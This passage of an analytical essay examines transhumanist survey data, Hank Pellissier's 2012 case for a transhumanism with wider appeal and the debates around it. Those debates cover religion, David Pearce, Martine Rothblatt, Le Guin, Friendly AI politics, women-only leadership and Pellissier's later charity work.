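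The technoprogressives were also 91% male and 91% white or European, close to Pellissier's figures. Both surveys drew on the same online circles, so this is weaker confirmation than two independent samples would give. When Hughes repeated the survey, in *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, the technoprogressive share had risen to 54%. Among technoprogressives, the share identifying as "democratic socialist" rose from 15% to 25%, while the share identifying as "progressive" fell from 54% to 33%.

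### The religion poll and Wesley J. Smith

In the Terasem survey, 81.4% of respondents said they were not religious, 9.5% were Christian, and Jews and Buddhists made up 1.8% each. The IEET had published a separate poll of its readers shortly before the survey, with similar results. In that poll, 59.88% were atheists, 10.78% agnostics, 10.78% Christians, 3.59% Buddhists, 3.59% Muslims and 1.2% Mormons. The two decimal places overstate the poll's precision. Every percentage fits a total of 167 answers, so there were probably 100 atheists and two Mormons.

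In June 2012, Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer who writes on bioethics and a persistent critic of transhumanism, cited this poll as "a little more evidence" for his long-held view that transhumanism is a religion. In his view, people are made to believe in something, and transhumanists look to technology for the hope and purpose that faith would have given them because they have mostly given up on God.

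The poll doesn't support Smith's claim that transhumanism is a substitute religion. An atheist majority is evidence for that only if one already accepts that everyone needs a religion, and by that reasoning any largely secular group, such as a physics department, would also count as a substitute religion. Smith's explanation also doesn't fit the 29% of readers who did have a religion or other belief system, and so had no obvious need for a substitute.

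Smith added that a transhumanist Buddhist, such as Hughes, was an "oxymoron", because transhumanists believe only in matter and Buddhists consider matter an illusion. Hughes had already argued against this kind of objection in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views* (2007). In Hughes's 2013 survey, 13% of the technoprogressives called themselves Buddhists.

Smith had better evidence by December 2014, when he wrote the First Things article about a conference on religion and transhumanism that Pellissier had organised in Piedmont. One speaker represented Terasem, the movement behind the survey's sponsor. Its members meet regularly for music, poetry and yoga, and two of its four core beliefs are that death is optional and that God is technological. Smith called it "a transhumanist church of sorts", which seems fair. Pellissier told the conference that he had been a Catholic,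 a hippie, a Daoist, a Quaker and a militant atheist before becoming a transhumanist, and that he was thinking of converting to Judaism.

Terasem is only one organisation, though, and it accepts members who keep their existing faith. Religious transhumanists have objected to Smith's habit of treating the whole movement as a rival religion. In a later article, Smith charged that transhumanists have no concept of the soul. Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, replied in *Wesley Smith Still Lies About Transhumanism* (2022) that this depends on the transhumanist, since the movement takes no position on souls.

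Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), a historian of Jewish thought, made a more careful version of Smith's case in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, arguing that transhumanism gives technology a religious significance. People can expect technology to save them from death and still call themselves "not religious", so neither poll is evidence against her claim. To test it, Pellissier would have had to ask his respondents what they hoped technology would do for them, how sure they were, and what would change their minds.

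## The argument for a transhumanism with wider appeal

Two months after the survey closed, Pellissier used its results to argue that transhumanism had the wrong message for most people. His essay of 16 September 2012 on his favourite transhumanist philosophers begins with the narrow group who had responded. They were mostly young, white and male, 64.4% were unmarried, and 37.9% worked in mathematics, science or computing. He wrote that the public wasn't joining them, that readership of the IEET blog was flat, and that friends whom transhumanists urged to read Ray Kurzweil or Aubrey de Grey found the books boring.

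Pellissier blamed transhumanism's limited appeal on a clash of temperaments. He suggested that the movement attracts people on the autistic spectrum, and he called the other 98.86% of humanity "Social Empaths". He described Social Empaths as chatty and emotional, and said they want a "softer, cuddlier" future with art, humour and intimacy, while transhumanists offer them robots, quantum physics and space travel. He concluded that the movement should promote thinkers who appeal to this majority. He expected this to be easy, because such thinkers already existed and transhumanists hadn't been listening to them.

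### Three thinkers

David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel, a project he calls "paradise engineering". In *Paradise-Engineering, Reprogramming the Biosphere*, Pearce gave the gene SCN9A as an example. Some mutations in it leave a person unable to feel pain, and others make the pain threshold extremely high or low, so parents might one day choose how sensitive to pain their children will be. People born without pain often injure themselves badly, which makes a high threshold more attractive than feeling no pain. Pearce expected the idea of reprogramming inherited genes to trouble people, and he limited his goal to *involuntary* suffering. Pellissier admired him for combining an ancient moral aim, which Pellissier traced to the Buddha, with a transhumanist's refusal to accept what evolution has produced.

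Pellissier used Martine Rothblatt, whose foundation had paid for the survey, as his example of technology serving family. When her daughter developed pulmonary hypertension, a life-threatening lung disease, Rothblatt founded a biotechnology company to develop a medicine for it. She changed sex after twelve years of marriage, and she and her wife, Bina Aspen, were still together after thirty. Her books, such as *Apartheid of Sex*, argue against sorting people into two fixed sexes. She also paid $125,000 for a talking robot modelled on Aspen. Pellissier wrote that it "thinks, feels, and tells jokes independently", but he gave no evidence that it felt anything, and there is no good reason to believe that a 2012 robot did.

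Pellissier admitted that the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin was the odd choice. Nobody else called her a transhumanist, and none of the 818 respondents had mentioned her. He chose her for three books. *The Left Hand of Darkness* describes a people without fixed sex, and *The Dispossessed* contrasts a capitalist planet with Anarres, an anarchist moon where nobody owns property. *The Word for World Is Forest* is a warning about environmental destruction.

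He argued that Le Guin had already shaped the movement. In the survey, 13.4% wanted a hermaphroditic body someday, 33% asked in comments for some fluidity between male and female, and "many" named "Anarchist-Taoist" as their favourite form of government. He acknowledged that most of them might not have read her, but said her utopia was "in the mind-hive now". By that reasoning, any respondent who shared one of her ideas would count as evidence of her influence, even if they had got it elsewhere.

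A commenter objected that Le Guin's Earthsea books were "very pro death". In one of them, *The Farthest Shore*, a wizard's attempt to live forever drains the world of magic and joy. Her work is therefore an awkward fit for a movement so interested in immortality. Anarres also has no government, whereas Hughes and Bostrom had founded the IEET for transhumanists who thought there should be one.

### Autism, empathy and the missing majority

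Pellissier had surveyed only people who were already interested in transhumanism, and they couldn't tell him why everyone else stayed away. The survey didn't measure autism or empathy, so his contrast between autistic technologists and Social Empaths is conjecture. He supported it with a reporter's joke that a 2010 transhumanist conference resembled an Asperger's convention, and with an unsourced estimate that half of NASA was autistic. He got his figure of 98.86% by subtracting the one child in 88 who was autistic according to Autism Speaks, an American charity, but people who aren't autistic need not be chatty or sentimental, and may well like robots.

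The theory also fails to explain why the movement was so small. If one person in 88 was autistic, there were about 80 million autistic people worldwide in 2012. Transhumanism had attracted only a tiny fraction of them, so whatever kept other people away was also keeping away nearly all autistic people.

In the comments, Pearce suggested that people often trade off "systematizing", or thinking in terms of rules and mechanisms, against empathising. He added that the reasons were poorly understood and that some people switch easily between the two. One self-described "Robot Cultist" in the thread had been a full-time animal rights activist and an Amnesty International prisoner of conscience.

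The survey is evidence against the view that transhumanists care only about gadgets. In these figures from Pellissier's later table, the last two columns combine his answer categories and leave out "don't know".

| Ambition | "Very much" interested | "Very much" or "quite a bit" | "Not much" or "don't care" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending poverty | 67.7% | 90.1% | 9.5% |
| Ending sexism | 56.1% | 79.4% | 19.8% |
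| Colonising Mars | 46.5% | 79.7% | 19.9% |
| Ending animal cruelty | 42.6% | 70.3% | 29.0% |
| Mining the asteroids | 41.5% | 76.3% | 23.3% |
| Colonising the Moon | 34.9% | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| Ending property and money | 32.7% | 52.4% | 45.5% |
| Ending sadness and unpleasant emotions | 25.6% | 46.6% | 50.9% |
| Ending gender | 16.2% | 27.9% | 69.3% |

More people were "very much" interested in ending sexism than in colonising Mars. Just over half had some interest in ending property and money, even though more than a quarter of the group were libertarians. Le Guin's androgynous society was less popular. About seven in ten had little or no interest in ending gender, although someone could want to change sex without wanting to abolish the categories.

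It is also unclear whether Pellissier's chosen thinkers would bring in outsiders. Even among the respondents, 58.1% didn't know who Pearce was and 66.1% didn't know who Rothblatt was. Among those who did, about 29% admired Pearce "very much" and 18% admired Rothblatt "very much", so much of their low standing is due to obscurity. Pellissier mentioned that Pearce had followings in Brazil and Colombia and at Stanford, but didn't say whether these followers were new to transhumanism.

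A commenter named René offered the simpler explanation that people resist the label "transhumanism" far more than the technologies. René said they readily buy convenient devices and accept treatments that keep them alive. If René was right, new philosophers would do little for the movement, but its aims might advance without them. Pellissier's own success as a writer also fits poorly with his theory. He listed "cognitive competition" among the things Social Empaths don't want, yet his essay comparing the IQs of ethnic groups was one of the institute's most-read articles the following year.

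### Sadness and suffering

Pellissier accused the movement of indifference to suffering because 50.9% of respondents had little or no interest in "ending sadness and unpleasant emotions". Pearce found this disconcerting and asked whether the figure was really that high. Pellissier confirmed it but relabelled the item "ending suffering". In his essay, he had also presented the answers as ratings of importance, although the question was which "inventions and ambitions" interested people.

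A commenter named Kennita objected that suffering differs from sadness. Unpleasant emotions push people to compete, succeed and avoid injury, while suffering is longer, more severe and involuntary. Kennita expected many more respondents to care about ending suffering, and Pellissier agreed that "ending suffering" would have been the better wording. His accusation therefore has little support, and other answers count against it. About nine in ten respondents were interested in ending poverty and a similar share in ending war, both of which cause a great deal of suffering.

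Pearce accepted that unpleasant emotions are useful, but thought it might be possible to keep their function without the unpleasantness. A person could detect and respond to a threat without feeling dread. He pointed to people who are naturally very happy and highly productive, and noted that wanting something is different from enjoying it. A commenter named Giulio worried that emotions are linked, so that removing jealousy might also weaken the ability to respond to threats. Pearce's happy people show that a good mood need not destroy motivation, but they still feel pain and fear, so they don't show that a mind could manage without bad feelings altogether.

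Giulio also doubted that transhumanists had to choose between Pellissier's vision and the older one. He called himself an old-school transhumanist who looked forward to abandoning his body for a cyborg one, but he welcomed the softer approach and thought the movement could have "one AND the other". This is a good answer where people can choose for themselves, since one person's cyborg body doesn't stop another from keeping a biological one, but it doesn't help with decisions that bind everyone, such as who governs.

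### Friendly AI and its owners

Pellissier wrote that Social Empaths do not want "supposedly-Friendly A.I. masters" ruling them through the schemes of "distinctly-unfriendly elitist inventors". Later in the essay he asked for "not just" Friendly AI but a transhumanism friendly to families, children, animals, women and the environment.

This worry is about who holds power. People who worked on Friendly AI mainly feared a machine that would not do what its makers intended. Pellissier's worry would remain even if they solved that problem, because an AI that faithfully served a small elite could give that elite control over everyone else. The point is serious, but he gave it only one sentence. He didn't explain how the inventors would gain such power, how the public might stop them, or how AI could become dangerous in technical terms. He also had no evidence of what the wider public thought about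 AI. In the comments, Pearce said that he thought the biggest threat to humanity was "in us" and that he was more concerned about nuclear war.

Ten months later, Hughes (2013) gave a fuller political argument in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*. Singularitarianism is the belief that the Singularity is coming and should be the main concern of people who think about the future. In its strongest form, it holds that greater-than-human intelligence will soon solve every problem, which makes other human projects pointless. Hughes compared this to expecting the Kingdom of Heaven, since a believer has no reason to make sacrifices now to redistribute wealth or cut carbon emissions. He thought singularitarianism appealed naturally to libertarians such as Peter Thiel and Peter Diamandis, who, he wrote, dismissed inequality and global warming as irrelevant.

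His survey of IEET readers only partly supports this. All the left-wingers who were not transhumanists were indifferent or opposed to singularitarianism, but only 40% of technoprogressives were, so distrust was the minority position among the institute's own allies. Radical leftists were more likely than everybody else to support it, by 58% to 45%. Hughes suggested that the revolutionary left has long been drawn to the idea of a sudden break with the old order. It's also unclear what people were supporting. Only 52% of singularitarianism's supporters agreed that emerging technologies would cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2050", compared with 31% of the others.

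Hughes accepted that AI might advance rapidly, but he expected its social effects to build up over time, which would give democratic governments a better chance of controlling them. He thought quasi-religious beliefs about the Singularity led people to overestimate the chance of a "hard take-off", in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable. Those beliefs might explain why people expect a hard take-off, but they aren't evidence against one. His confidence in democratic control depends heavily on a hard take-off being unlikely, because legislatures and regulators are slow.

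Unlike Pellissier, Hughes asked what controlling AI would involve, and he raised its possible harms as open questions. International police action against unsafe AI might resemble the efforts against other weapons of mass destruction that led to the invasion of Iraq. Off-switches on the internet might contain a dangerous AI, but they would also help governments such as China's repress their people.

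### Women-only leadership

In February 2011, Pellissier and Pearce had considered a more drastic change in who holds power, in *Women-Only Leadership: Would it Prevent War?* Pearce later wrote in the comments under Pellissier's 2012 essay that women-only leadership would make war less likely but would not rule it out. He argued from evolution that males almost always carry out the attacks on neighbouring groups among both chimpanzees and humans. He thought most men still had the psychology of hunter-warriors, which could be catastrophic in a world with nuclear weapons.

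Pearce had framed the idea as a law in his manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, writing that allowing only women to stand for national office "would probably save hundreds of millions of lives this century". Mia Lombardi, a student at the University of Birmingham, quoted this and called it unrealistic in *Would a World In Which Women Dominated Key Leadership Positions Contain Less Violent Conflict?* (2012), published by E-International Relations. She pointed to the militaristic records of Margaret Thatcher, Golda Meir and Indira Gandhi, and argued that ethnic tension and resource shortages would still cause wars.

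Other well-known figures share Pearce's basic claim. The psychologist Steven Pinker called women "a pacifying force" throughout history, though Project Syndicate's *When Women Lead* replied that war and peace depend on leaders' skills, not their gender. Lawfare, a national security website, quotes Barack Obama's view that with more women in high office "there would be less war", and notes that men lead almost all the countries now going to war. This is weak evidence, because men also lead most of the countries at peace. Lombardi's examples of Thatcher, Meir and Gandhi are weak evidence too, because all three rose through male-dominated systems, and an all-female system might promote different women.

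The law would not need a large effect to reach Pearce's figure. If a nuclear war would kill four billion people, making it five percentage points less likely would save 200 million lives on average. But nobody knows either number, and the law would have to bind every nuclear-armed state, including those without free elections.

Such a law is incompatible with democratic equality because it would bar about half of all adults from national office because of their sex. A defender could say that men excluded women for most of history, and that preventing a nuclear war matters more than anyone's right to run. That argument would give up equality in an emergency, and it would need much better evidence than Pearce had. Milder alternatives include electing more women without a new law, or setting a quota that guarantees women a share of seats while men remain eligible for the rest. Lombardi argues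 in E-International Relations for an equal number of men and women in power, which would address the same worry without excluding anyone.

The law would also conflict with other ideas Pellissier was promoting. Officials would have to decide who counted as a woman, using the fixed categories Rothblatt wanted to abolish. Pearce hoped that genetic intervention and cultural change would overcome competitive status-seeking, which would remove his reason for excluding men. By 2012 he wasn't campaigning for women-only government, partly because he doubted it was politically feasible.

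### Charity and limits on wealth

Over the next few years, Pellissier moved from promoting philosophers to raising money. In his 2014 talk on religion and charity, he described the collection of mobile phones for Africa that had disappointed him. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's summary, the only donors were his Catholic mother, his brother and a Mormon philanthropist, while atheist transhumanists gave nothing. Pellissier said charity had become his religion. He asked transhumanists to give more, to be more tolerant of religious people, and to care about fairness as well as longer lives for the privileged. He called combining transhumanism with aid work "transhumanitarianism".

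The same year, Pellissier said he found it appalling that people wanted to go to Mars while millions were starving. In 2015, his Brighter Brains Institute built an orphanage in Uganda that was promoted as the world's first atheist orphanage. The charity became Humanist Global Charity in 2020 and the Humanist Mutual Aid Network in 2023. The Mormon Transhumanist Association describes the charity's work as secular support for people at risk in Africa and South Asia.

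Pellissier also returned to political argument in November 2020, when he published *A Modest Proposal for Global Egalitarianism* with the Hampton Institute, a left-wing think tank. In 2025 he took up limitarianism, the view that individual wealth should be capped, and set up a website to campaign for sharing both wealth and power. His charity work had depended on donors' goodwill, which had proved unreliable in the phone collection. A limit on wealth would instead depend on a government willing to enforce it.
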